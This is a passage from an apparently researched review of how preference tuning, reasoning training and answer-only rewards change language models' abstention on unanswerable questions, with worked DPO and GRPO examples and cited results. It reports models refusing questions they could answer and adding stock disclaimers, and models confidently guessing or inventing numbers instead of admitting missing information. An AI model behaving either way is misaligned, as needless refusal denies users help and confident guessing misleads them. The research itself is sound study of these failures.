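Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ is the rejected one. The model being trained gives response y the probability π(y|x), and a fixed reference model, usually the model after SFT, gives it the probability π_ref(y|x). The logistic function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A larger value of the constant β keeps the trained model closer to the reference model.

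The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a person prefers one response over another is σ of the difference between the responses' rewards. Rafailov and colleagues express each reward through the ratio of the two models' probabilities for that response, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the difference.

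Suppose the prompt asks which country will host the 2050 Olympics. The preferred response is "I'm sorry, but I can't give a definite answer to that", and the other is "Spain will host them". The reference model gives the disclaimer a probability of 10% and the answer 40%. (Whole sentences have much lower probabilities in practice, but only the ratios matter here.) At the start the model is identical to the reference, so the expression in the square brackets is 0, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Now suppose that β is 0.1 and that training raises the disclaimer to 20% and lowers the answer to 20%:

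0.1 × [log(0.20 ÷ 0.10) − log(0.20 ÷ 0.40)] = 0.1 × 1.386 = 0.139

σ(0.139) = 0.535, and the loss falls to −log 0.535 = 0.626

This calculation doesn't use the reason the disclaimer was the better response. The pair is equally consistent with the lesson that nobody chooses Olympic hosts so far ahead and the lesson that responses should begin with an apology and a refusal to commit. If the preferred response had been "Nobody has chosen the 2050 host yet", the same change in probabilities would have reduced the loss by the same amount. But that sentence wouldn't make sense as a reply to a question about a dog's dose of medicine, while the stock disclaimer fits almost any question.

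### How a disclaimer could spread to other questions

A model uses the same parameters for every question, so an update on one question changes its responses to others. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, break this effect down into factors. If the model takes one training step on question u, its response to another question o changes by approximately

change in log π(y|o) ≈ −η × A(o) × K(o, u) × G(u)

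The learning rate η is the size of the step, and G(u) is the difference between the model's prediction on u and the target in the training example. K(o, u) measures how similarly the model treats the two cases, that is, how much a change that affects one also affects the other. A(o) depends on the model's current predictions for o. Training on u barely changes the predictions for o when K is close to zero, but changes them when K is large, even if the change is wrong for o.

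In the worked pair, the disclaimer's probability on the Olympics question rose from 10% to 20%, so its odds rose from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. If half of this change, measured in logarithms, carried over to other questions, the disclaimer's odds on those questions would rise by a factor of 1.5. On the question about the dog's dose, a disclaimer that started at 10% would rise to 14%. On the question of who wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, which has a well-known answer, it would rise from 1% to 1.5%. One step of this size does little harm, but a dataset may contain thousands of pairs in which a similar phrase is the preferred response.

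Other preference pairs can stop the spread of disclaimers. Pairs that rank a correct answer above a disclaimer make disclaimers less likely on answerable questions, and pairs that rank a specific explanation above a stock phrase make the model more likely to give reasons. The DPO loss itself favors neither outcome, so its effect on disclaimers depends on which comparisons the dataset contains.

Ren and Sutherland found some of this spread in experiments, though they did not study disclaimers. They trained six small models, with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets and tracked the probabilities of various responses to 500 of the prompts. During supervised fine-tuning, the preferred response to one training question also became steadily more likely as a response to unrelated training questions. They suggest this explains why a tuned model sometimes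 answers a question with phrases or facts that belong to another.

They also found that training on one ChatGPT response raised the probability of other ChatGPT responses, no matter how much their meanings differed. Disclaimers in a dataset may therefore spread more easily if a single model wrote most of them than if many people did, although no one seems to have tested this.

Their models' behavior during DPO was less expected. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, so it can fall even when the preferred response becomes less likely. In the Olympics example, suppose the disclaimer drops from 10% to 5% and the answer "Spain" from 40% to 5%. The difference is again 1.386 and the loss 0.626, although the model now gives the disclaimer half as often.

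Ren and Sutherland observed this decline. Over eight passes through the data, all the responses they followed lost probability, including the preferred ones, while the log-probability of the model's own most likely wording rose from −113 to −63. They call this the *squeezing effect*. Lowering the probability of an already unlikely response moves most of the freed probability to whatever was most likely before. The effect is strongest when other models or people wrote the responses in the pairs, because the model in training is then likely to give both a low probability. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still describes the effect as an important unsolved problem of DPO and proposes a change to the training algorithm to reduce it.

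Squeezing could either increase or decrease abstention. A model that already tends to open with an apology would do so more often, while one that tends to name a country would give the country it already ranked most likely with more confidence, even though the preferred response in the dataset was a disclaimer.

### The pull toward confident answers

If the people or the reward model labeling the pairs prefer confident answers, training with the same loss makes abstention rarer. A rater who sees "Give her 100 mg" next to "How much does she weigh?" may choose the first response because it looks complete, especially if the rater does not notice that the weight is missing. With the labels swapped, the loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give the dose and less likely to ask for the dog's weight. The model can generalize this behavior to other questions, just as it can with a disclaimer.

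Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that faulty reward models taught reasoning models to give definite and confident responses, which might explain why these models abstained less when allowed to reason for longer. They did not measure this bias. The decline in refusals that Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* is consistent with it, but they compared finished models, so their study cannot show whether the preference labels were responsible.

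*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) reports that some developers deliberately leave all refusals out of public tuning datasets because they want models that refuse less than the leading commercial ones. A filter that searches for phrases such as "I cannot" would presumably remove justified abstentions along with unwanted refusals, so a model trained on the remaining data would see only answers.

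Average recall rose during DPO in Tülu, so other effects of the training evidently outweighed the pull toward confident answers overall. This result comes from one preference dataset, and its makers also trained the model on examples of justified noncompliance. A dataset without such examples could well have the opposite effect.

### Whether disclaimers become uniform

A common criticism of preference tuning is that it makes models give the same boilerplate disclaimer whatever is wrong with the question. A direct test would collect abstentions on several kinds of unanswerable question, before and after preference tuning, and measure how much the wording or stated reason varies between kinds. No published study appears to have done this. The criticism is therefore an inference from how DPO works and from related research, which has mixed results.

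The Tülu results are evidence against the claim that DPO teaches models to attach a disclaimer to questions of every kind, including answerable ones. That would have lowered precision throughout, but Kirichenko and colleagues note a loss only on stale questions. The Inspect Evals rerun gives some reason to doubt their precision figures, though it tested a different model. Precision also doesn't measure whether a model gives the same reason every time, because a model that abstained on exactly the right questions, but always with the same sentence, would have perfect precision.

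*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) comes closer to measuring uniformity. The researchers took OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, at successive stages of training and sampled 16 responses to each prompt on 15 tasks, such as summarizing, mathematics and story writing. They measured how much the responses to each prompt differed in meaning. In the ordinary instruction-following version, SFT removed 38% of the base model's diversity, DPO another 23% and the final reinforcement learning stage 5%, leaving 34%.

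The split between SFT and DPO depended on the data. In the version trained for reasoning, SFT on solutions from only two teacher models removed 62% of the diversity and DPO removed 4%. The instruction-following version started from this reasoning version after SFT, so its 38% is what remained of a larger loss after more varied training data had restored some diversity. SFT removed more diversity than DPO in both versions, so this evidence does not support blaming preference tuning alone.

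Karouzos and colleagues found that the variety of word sequences in these models' output stayed level or increased, while the variety of meaning fell. In story writing, the reasoning version's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, and its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. If disclaimers follow the same pattern, a tuned model would express one stock reason in many ways, and a search for fixed phrases would miss most of the repetition.

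The main limitation is that Karouzos and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt, whereas the criticism that responses are boilerplate concerns variety across prompts. If all 16 of a model's responses to a question correctly identify the ladder's length as missing, their diversity is low even though the reason is right every time. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work by Kirk and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced both kinds of variety, but that work did not focus on unanswerable questions either.

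### Refusals in the training data

Models might pick up stock disclaimers from the tuning data itself. Von Recum and colleagues gathered 8,650 refusals from public tuning datasets and sorted them into 16 categories. Some categories cover things a model *should not* do, such as helping with a crime, and the rest cover things it *cannot* do. The second group includes separate categories for missing context, facts after the training cutoff, facts nobody knows and invalid premises, which correspond fairly well to the kinds of unanswerable questions in AbstentionBench.

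Many of the refusals gave no reason, and were often one short sentence. To test how recognizable the reasons were, four people independently labeled 501 of the refusals. All four agreed on a single category in 27% of cases, while in about 10% they chose four or more different categories between them. When a response does not state its reason, the annotator has to infer it from the user's request. Such examples train a model to refuse without including the reason, which is close to what the critics of boilerplate describe.

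However, annotators seldom added other labels to refusals they had put under missing context or the training cutoff, which suggests that these responses made their reasons fairly clear. Von Recum and colleagues also made the 501 examples deliberately difficult by selecting for diversity and favoring unusual cases, so the low agreement overstates how vague refusals in the data usually are.

The way they collected the full set probably had the opposite effect. They searched for texts similar to the average of known refusals, which favors typical phrasing and could make refusals look more alike than they are. More than half of the collection comes from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of chatbot conversations, and the rest from similar logs and instruction datasets. None of these sources consists of preference pairs, so the collection shows what a model might imitate during SFT, but not which disclaimers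 the pairs used for DPO favor.

### Fine-tuning on fixed refusals

Researchers have also deliberately trained models to give stock refusals. In an early example from 2023, the R-Tuning method fine-tuned models to add a fixed expression of doubt to their answers on questions they had previously got wrong. The tuned models then refused nearly all the questions in several sets of unanswerable ones. Von Recum and colleagues cite the method as evidence that refusing is a general skill that carries over to new tasks. It is equally good evidence that a single phrase can carry over, because the models expressed doubt in the same words whether a premise was false or the answer was unknown. Chatbots showed the same habit in 2023 when they added generic advice to consult a doctor to many health answers, though this does not show which stage of training was responsible.

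A later experiment found much less transfer. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B complete factual sentences, such as ones about where a person was born, and divided its errors into two types. In an *associated* error, the model relies on a strong but misleading link, such as giving Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago because texts often mention him with that city. In an *unassociated* error, the model has almost no information about the person and gives a plausible city. The researchers distinguished the two by blocking the model's internal access to the person's name and measuring how much its prediction changed.

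They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 unassociated errors, replacing each response with one of ten refusal templates, and on 1,000 correct answers, which they left unchanged. In a test on 200 new examples of each type, the model refused 82% of the unassociated errors but only 28% of the associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of the facts it had originally got right. When trained on associated errors instead, the model refused only 33% of associated errors and 23.5% of unassociated ones.

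Cheang and colleagues conclude that refusals do not transfer well between types of error. After training on unassociated errors, the model refused associated errors no more often than correct facts, so the training had not helped it single them out. These percentages imply 279 refusals over all 600 test examples, and 59 of them, about one in five, were unnecessary because the model had got the fact right.

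This result only partly supports the charge of boilerplate. The templates spread to questions where they did not belong, as the spillover argument predicts, but the large difference between 82% and 28% shows that even a fixed phrase can spread unevenly. Cheang and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's hidden states. The hidden states for unassociated errors were similar to one another, which gave training a common pattern to attach the refusal to, while those for associated errors largely overlapped with those for correct answers. By the same reasoning, a disclaimer learned on questions about the future might spread to other questions about the future but rarely appear in answers to word problems with a missing number.

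The experiment is a limited guide to preference tuning because it used SFT and all its questions had answers. The researchers also counted a response as a refusal only if it matched one of the templates, so they could not have detected a change in wording or a more specific reason. A better test would run the Tülu versions on the kinds of question labeled in AbstentionBench. That test could use an inexpensive classifier that Von Recum and colleagues trained to sort refusals by reason, which agreed with the majority of their annotators in 52% of cases, against about 8% by chance. The classifier is too inaccurate to judge single responses, but it might be accurate enough to show whether the reasons models give for refusing questions with false premises and questions with missing facts become more alike from one training stage to the next.

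## Reasoning models compared with their instruct counterparts

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with their instruct counterparts and found that reasoning training came with the largest drops in average recall they measured.

| Model | Abstention recall | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 0.46 | 0.81 |
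| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| s1.1 32B | 0.43 | 0.80 |

Recall fell by 20 percentage points in the Llama pair and by 28 in the Qwen pair. The mean is 24, so the published figure of "24%" is a fall in percentage points. The relative loss was 30% of correct abstentions in the Llama pair and 39% in the Qwen pair, or about a third overall. Llama 3.3 wrongly answered 34% of the questions that called for abstention, and R1 Distill answered 54%. Qwen 2.5 wrongly answered 29%, and s1.1 answered 57%. F1 also fell, so any reduction in abstentions on answerable questions did not make up for the lost recall.

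Recall also fell on the mathematics and science datasets, where reasoning training should help most. A trade-off between solving problems and abstaining does not explain this drop well for the Llama pair. Llama 3.3 already solved over 97% of the answerable problems in the GSM8K variant and in UMWP. R1 Distill did slightly worse on both and still abstained much less often when information was missing. Its clear gain in accuracy was on GPQA, which is multiple-choice.

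Both reasoning models learned by imitation. DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning, but the distilled versions learned from long solutions that R1 had written, as Hashemi, Bamgbose and colleagues note in *DNR Bench* (2025). The developers of s1.1 fine-tuned Qwen on about a thousand worked solutions. Comparing these models with their instruct counterparts therefore cannot show how reinforcement learning affects abstention. A model that imitates solutions ending in an answer could learn to always give one, however the model that wrote them was trained.

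Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct answers discourages abstention. In their results, only Tülu's RLVR stage isolates such a reward, and it lowered recall by just one or two points. That stage was not meant to teach long chains of thought, so it is weak evidence of how reinforcement learning affected R1.

A reasoning model can still abstain often, as OpenAI's o1 does. OpenAI trained o1 to reason with reinforcement learning. Its average recall was 0.66, the same as Llama 3.3's and 20 points above R1 Distill's, and its accuracy was almost the same as R1 Distill's. o1 has no published instruct counterpart. The closest available comparison is GPT-4o, which had a recall of 0.69, but OpenAI has not said how the two models are related.

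### Longer reasoning in the same model

Kirichenko and colleagues also varied the length of a model's reasoning. They interrupted s1.1, a reasoning model, after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens (word fragments) and made it give a final response. Because every run used the same model, the differences reflect the length of the reasoning and not the training. Accuracy on the mathematics and science datasets rose with the token limit, but recall did not improve on the GSM8K variant and fell on UMWP.

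R1 Distill behaved similarly on the GPQA and MMLU mathematics variants, where a larger budget generally raised accuracy and lowered recall. On the GSM8K variant and UMWP, the budget had little effect because the model often finished its reasoning in fewer than 512 tokens.

Recall may be higher at small budgets because the model has not finished working, rather than because longer thought makes it less likely to recognize that information is missing. A model interrupted after 512 tokens may have no answer yet, and the judge would count a response saying so as an abstention. With 4,096 tokens, the same model has had time to make an assumption and finish the calculation. If this explanation is right, the model should also abstain more often on answerable questions at small budgets, which could be checked by measuring precision at each budget.

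Kirichenko and colleagues measured o1's recall at the low, medium and high reasoning effort settings that OpenAI offers users, and the results were mixed.

| Dataset | Recall at low effort | Recall at medium effort (the default) | Recall at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA variant | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| GSM8K variant | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| MMLU mathematics variant | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

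On GPQA, recall was highest at medium effort and 15 to 18 points lower at low and high effort. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so each of these recall figures is uncertain by at least seven points, but the differences look too large to be chance alone. On the other two datasets, recall fell by one and three points from low to high effort, which is too little to establish a trend. Kirichenko and colleagues note that they cannot tell what the effort setting changes inside OpenAI's system. The evidence that longer reasoning reduces abstention therefore comes from s1.1 and R1 Distill, and only on some of the datasets.

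### Inserted text, forced stopping and recalled problems

The procedure for running the reasoning models may itself have discouraged abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues allowed up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning and then inserted a marker to end it. After the marker, they added "Final Answer:" for s1.1, following the model's developers, and a similar heading for R1 Distill. The instruct models received no such heading.

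In worked solutions, an answer nearly always follows the heading "Final Answer:". A statement such as "The problem does not give the ladder's length" would be an unusual continuation, especially for a model recently trained to imitate many worked solutions. Some of the 24-point fall may therefore come from the heading. Giving the instruct models the same heading would show how much, but Kirichenko and colleagues do not describe such a test.

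The limit on reasoning may also have contributed to some failures. In two of the s1.1 failures that Kirichenko and colleagues quote, the chain of thought breaks off before the model reaches a conclusion. On the question about the sliding ladder, s1.1 tried several lengths, including 5 and 6 meters, and was still testing the answer options when its reasoning stopped. It then answered 6√2, option B. On the GPQA copy that asks where "they" met, its reasoning stopped in the middle of a sentence about proteins, and it chose "ribosome to the proteasome". With a higher limit, s1.1 might have concluded that the questions were unanswerable, or it might have kept guessing.

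Results from DNR Bench show that a token limit can strongly affect such a comparison. Hashemi and colleagues wrote 150 prompts to draw reasoning models into needless work, and 50 of the prompts lacked the information needed for an answer. The table gives the share of those 50 that each model handled correctly within 1,000 tokens, first with the question alone and then with added instructions on when not to answer.

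| Model | Question alone | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42% | 98% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 12% | 82% |
| R1 Distill Llama 70B | 6% | 62% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 4% | 56% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 20% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 0% | 2% |

GPT-4o scored far higher than every reasoning model, but the low scores of o3-mini and R1 are partly due to a limit on output length, since both often write more than 1,000 tokens before responding. When Hashemi and colleagues gave instructions and removed the limit, both models did better than GPT-4o on average across the five categories of prompt. GPT-4o is not the instruct counterpart of any model in the table, and it also generated many of the prompts, which may have favored it.

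Forced stopping probably does not explain most of the fall in abstention reported in AbstentionBench. On the GSM8K variant and UMWP, R1 Distill usually stopped reasoning well before the limit and still abstained much less than Llama 3.3. If forced stopping caused the guessing, recall should also have been lowest at the smallest budgets, but the budget experiment showed no sign of this. The heading is harder to rule out as a cause.

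Memory could also affect the results, because three of the benchmark's datasets consist of well-known problems with their context deleted. A model that saw the original problem during pretraining might supply the missing facts from memory. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a popular set of mathematics problems, and asked them to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and reached the correct answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set that Qwen is unlikely to have seen, neither model completed any problem word for word.

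In one case Wu and colleagues gave models only the start of a problem, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B recalled the original condition, that 2²⁴ be a perfect nth power, and solved the problem correctly. Llama made up a different problem. A judge who saw only the fragment and Qwen's answer would wrongly think that Qwen had invented the condition.

The evidence bears only indirectly on AbstentionBench, because Wu and colleagues tested other problems and much smaller models. Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2% of the truncated problems, so recall varies a good deal even among Qwen models of one size. Wu and colleagues also kept the beginning of each problem, whereas AbstentionBench keeps only the final question. A model would have to recall what came before the question, which is probably harder than continuing a familiar text.

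Memorization alone also cannot explain why a reasoning model differs from its instruct counterpart, since both come from the same pretrained model. Long reasoning would have to make the model more likely to retrieve a memorized answer, perhaps by giving it more attempts. Recall fell more in the Qwen pair, as this explanation predicts, but it also fell by 20 points in the Llama pair, and Wu and colleagues found little memorization in the one Llama model they examined at this length. In the ladder problem, s1.1 seems to have tried common textbook values rather than retrieved the right one from memory. Researchers could test the explanation by checking how often a model's answer to a truncated problem matches the answer to the original.

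### Six further pairs and a human baseline

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) report a replication that removes some of these difficulties. They let each model write freely, up to 10,000 tokens, with no inserted heading. The reasoning models came from six families and had 4 to 32 billion parameters. Six of them had instruct counterparts: Qwen3 at 4B and 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B, Falcon-H1 7B, Phi-4-mini, and R1 Distill Llama 8B, which was paired with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

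The test questions came from AbstentionBench and QuestBench, 500 from each. QuestBench contains school mathematics problems with a single quantity removed, together with answerable problems of the same type. Removing one quantity leaves a more natural gap than deleting the whole context. Each model's prompt included a warning that information might be missing, with instructions to abstain and stop reasoning at once if so. Because the prompt explicitly allowed abstention, this is a demanding test of the claim that reasoning models answer too readily.

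Every reasoning model abstained correctly less often than it answered correctly, while the instruct models overall showed the opposite pattern. Tsvilodub and colleagues report the differences in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of a correct response divided by the chance of an incorrect one. For the reasoning models, the log-odds were 0.96 lower for abstaining than for answering, and this difference was 1.67 larger than for the instruct models.

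For example, a reasoning model that solves 75% of answerable questions has odds of 3. Lowering the log-odds by 0.96 divides the odds by 2.6, to 1.15, so the model would correctly abstain on 53% of unanswerable questions. For an instruct model with the same accuracy, the log-odds of abstaining would be 0.71 higher than those of answering (1.67 − 0.96), so it would correctly abstain on 86%. These percentages are only illustrative, because the two coefficients come from separate regressions and the models differ in accuracy.

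The figure of 1.67 is an imperfect measure of lost abstention because it would also be positive if reasoning training made a model better at answering and left its abstention unchanged. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that reasoning models abstain worse than instruct models, but this statistic combines any such loss with the gain in accuracy.

The instruct models' advantage at abstaining rather than answering appeared in only four of the six pairs, and the discussion doesn't identify the other two or explain why they differ. Developers use different methods to train reasoning models, so reasoning training may not have a single effect. Some pairs are also less closely matched than those in AbstentionBench. For instance, DeepSeek trained R1 Distill Llama 8B from the base version of Llama 3.1, not from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model it is compared with.

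Free generation avoids the inserted heading and largely avoids forced stopping, but the models may still rely on memory, because the QuestBench problems derive from GSM8K and may be in the training data. The judge, a Qwen3 model, also saw the correct abstention label, as in AbstentionBench, but this would not necessarily create a difference between the two models in a pair.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also gave people a similar task. They recruited 126 native English speakers online and excluded those who failed an attention check, leaving 83. Half of the 24 questions were mathematics problems from QuestBench, and half were common-sense questions from AbstentionBench. Overall, 12 were answerable and 12 were not. Each participant saw six questions. For each one, they first chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", then typed either the answer or an explanation of what was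 missing. Some questions were worth more points than others, and the points counted toward a small bonus.

The participants recognized unanswerable questions more often than chance, but they were better at recognizing answerable ones, mainly in mathematics. All the reasoning models abstained less reliably than the participants, with a difference of 1.03 in log-odds. The participants spent about the same time on both types of question, with an estimated difference of 3% and a plausible range from 13% less time on one type to 21% more. The reasoning models wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and probably more.

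The human results are an imperfect standard for judging the models. Participants had seen worked examples of both types and had a button for "Not definitively answerable", so they knew what form a correct response should take. The models received a warning but had to write the abstention themselves. The researchers also chose the 24 questions for participants partly for how natural they sounded, while the models faced a thousand less carefully selected ones. The analysis did not include about a third of the recruits. The study gives good reason to think that attentive people can do the task, but the size of the gap between people and models is much less certain.

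People and models also tended to make different kinds of mistakes. A participant who was asked who the prime minister is might name their own country's. A reasoning model was more likely to make up a plausible number, such as a typical campus enrollment, and calculate with it.

### Switching reasoning on and off

Many newer models can run with or without a chain of thought. Comparing the two modes holds the model's parameters fixed, unlike comparing separately trained models. It measures the effect of reasoning before responding, but not the effect of reasoning training.

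The most extensive comparison of this kind is in *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, October 2026), which uses 1,000 questions written for the study about the video game Minecraft. Of these, 300 concern features that the game's wiki first described after March 31, 2025. The researchers checked that the models were unlikely to know these features, so the right response is to admit not knowing. Thirteen of the models can run with or without reasoning. For each of seven of them, the table gives the share of the 300 questions on which the model admitted not knowing, first with the question alone and then with five passages from the older wiki.

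| Model | Question alone, reasoning off | Question alone, reasoning on | With passages, reasoning off | With passages, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 6.7% | 87.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 65.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 17.0% | 2.8% | 57.7% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 23.0% | 22.2% | 35.0% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 49.0% | 11.4% | 44.7% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 41.7% | 21.7% | 51.7% | 58.0% |
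| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 18.7% | 3.1% | 46.3% | 38.9% |

When models were given only the question, reasoning significantly reduced correct abstention in eight of the thirteen models and significantly increased it in none. Across all thirteen, correct abstention fell by an average of 14 points. When models were also given passages, the average fall was about one point. Reasoning raised correct abstention in five models, all from the Qwen3 series, and lowered it in the other eight, though by only 0.3 points in Qwen3 32B. Reasoning may have helped the Qwen3 models detect that the passages did not contain the answer, but it did not help Gemma 4 or Qwen3.5 do so.

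How these results compare with AbstentionBench depends partly on what the models said instead of "I don't know." Thakur and colleagues asked how much protection copper horse armor gives in a game. With reasoning on, Qwen3 32B replied that the game does not recognize the item, so it would give no protection. The game had added the item after the cutoff, so the model was wrong to treat an item it did not recognize as nonexistent. Thakur and colleagues call this a *premise denial* and do not count it as a correct abstention. In the test without passages, premise denials replaced lost abstentions more often than any other kind of response did.

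AbstentionBench's judge would probably count many of these denials as abstentions, because it counts disputing a premise as abstention. When Thakur and colleagues counted premise denials as abstentions, their findings about reasoning changed, so much of the fall they report is a change in the reason the models gave for not answering. Denials may have been more common because the prompt did not mention that the game might have newer items.

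Part of the fall also reflects fewer unnecessary abstentions. When given passages, Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 79% of the answerable questions with reasoning off and 96% with it on, and its accuracy on them rose from 57% to 70%. It lost 14 points on the unanswerable questions, so which mode is better depends on how serious a wrong answer would be.

The medical study *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found a weaker effect in the same direction. On multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain, Qwen models chose that option slightly less often when reasoning was turned on.

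Switching reasoning off may not stop it completely. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) examines models that continue to write out reasoning after the user has turned it off. If this happened in DeclineCraft, the true effect of reasoning could be larger than the measured one. None of the thirteen switchable models is among the current leaders, and there appears to be no published test of unanswerable questions that turns reasoning on and off in a leading model.

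### Results on stated confidence

Reasoning looks more helpful when researchers ask models how confident they are. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with instruct versions on six datasets. Each model answered each question and then placed its confidence in one of ten ranges, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model was better calibrated on every measure, meaning its stated confidence was a better guide to whether it was right.

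For Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, the counterpart of s1.1 in AbstentionBench, the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy on a set of trivia questions was 12.9 percentage points. For R1 Distill Qwen 32B it was 4.2 points. The two models were about equally accurate, so more knowledge cannot account for the improvement. Yoon and colleagues found that calibration improved gradually as the models reasoned, considering alternatives and going back over earlier steps.

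They also report a large improvement for Qwen3 32B with reasoning turned on. That result needs checking, because their tables show identical scores for Qwen3 with reasoning and QwQ, a different model, on every measure and dataset. One set of scores was probably copied by mistake.

A model can be well calibrated and still rarely abstain. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, every question had an answer, and the instructions required every model to choose one. R1 Distill rarely stated a confidence below 55%, even when it was wrong. Three of the reasoning models also seldom assessed their confidence until the researchers inserted text that made them do so. Nothing in AbstentionBench prompted the models to do this, and a model that internally assigned its answer a 55% chance of being correct would still have failed by giving it instead of abstaining.

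Other studies find less benefit. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares reasoning and instruct models from seven families. The reasoning models acknowledged uncertainty far more often, in 25% to 85% of responses depending on the benchmark, compared with 4% to 28% for the instruct models. However, the two groups' confidence was about equally well calibrated.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) found that larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident. The models had to judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health, which is a different task from recognizing why a question cannot be answered. Reasoning models got 48.7% of these judgments right, whereas a system that could search for evidence got 89.3%. The models mainly lacked information about what the experts had concluded, which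 a longer chain of thought could not supply.

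## Why rewarding only correct answers discourages abstention

The distilled models imitate solutions from R1, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. Such a reward should make abstention rarer. To see why, suppose a response earns 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and the model's best guess has probability p of being correct.

expected reward for guessing = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

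expected reward for abstaining = 0

If a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A blind guess among four options scores 0.25 on average and an answer with a 2% chance of being right scores 0.02, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this holds whatever a model believes about which answers are correct.

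### How one update lowers the chance of abstaining

Reinforcement learning arrives at the same result by trial and error. In a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several responses to the same problem. The algorithm then gives each response an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − mean reward in the group) ÷ (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes eight responses to a solvable problem.

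| Response | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Wrong answer | 4 | 0 | −0.58 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | 0 | −0.58 |

The update penalizes "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong answer. But all six answers, correct and wrong, work through the problem and commit to a result. Their advantages add up to about +1.15, and those of the two abstentions to −1.15, so the update makes committing to an answer more likely overall. In general, if a is the share of responses that abstain and p is the share of the answers that are correct, the net push toward answering is proportional to a × (1 − a) × p.

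This product is zero if the model never solves the problem. All eight rewards are then 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model doesn't change. The pressure against abstention therefore comes from problems that the model sometimes solves. This pressure affects unanswerable questions only indirectly, much as preference tuning on one question can lead a model to add a disclaimer to its answer to another.

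### Penalties for wrong answers

If a wrong answer costs λ points and an abstention still earns 0, guessing pays only when

p − λ × (1 − p) > 0, which means p > λ ÷ (1 + λ)

A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 at 75%, and a penalty of 9 at 90%. In the group of eight, a penalty of 1 raises the advantage of "I don't know" from −0.58 to +0.30, because only a third of the answers were correct. With four correct answers and two wrong ones, the advantage would be −0.30.

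*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) trained the same model with both kinds of reward. The two-level reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. Rewards of 1 and 0 would have the same effect, because the advantage formula removes differences in scale and offset. The three-level reward gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The table shows averages across four sets of factual questions for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, working from memory.

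| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the Instruct model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Two-level reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The two-level reward eliminated abstention. Correct answers rose by 4.6 points and wrong answers by 10.2, which is an improvement only if a wrong answer is no worse than an abstention. The three-level reward more than halved the wrong answers, but accuracy was about one point lower than the untrained model's and nearly six points lower than with the two-level reward.

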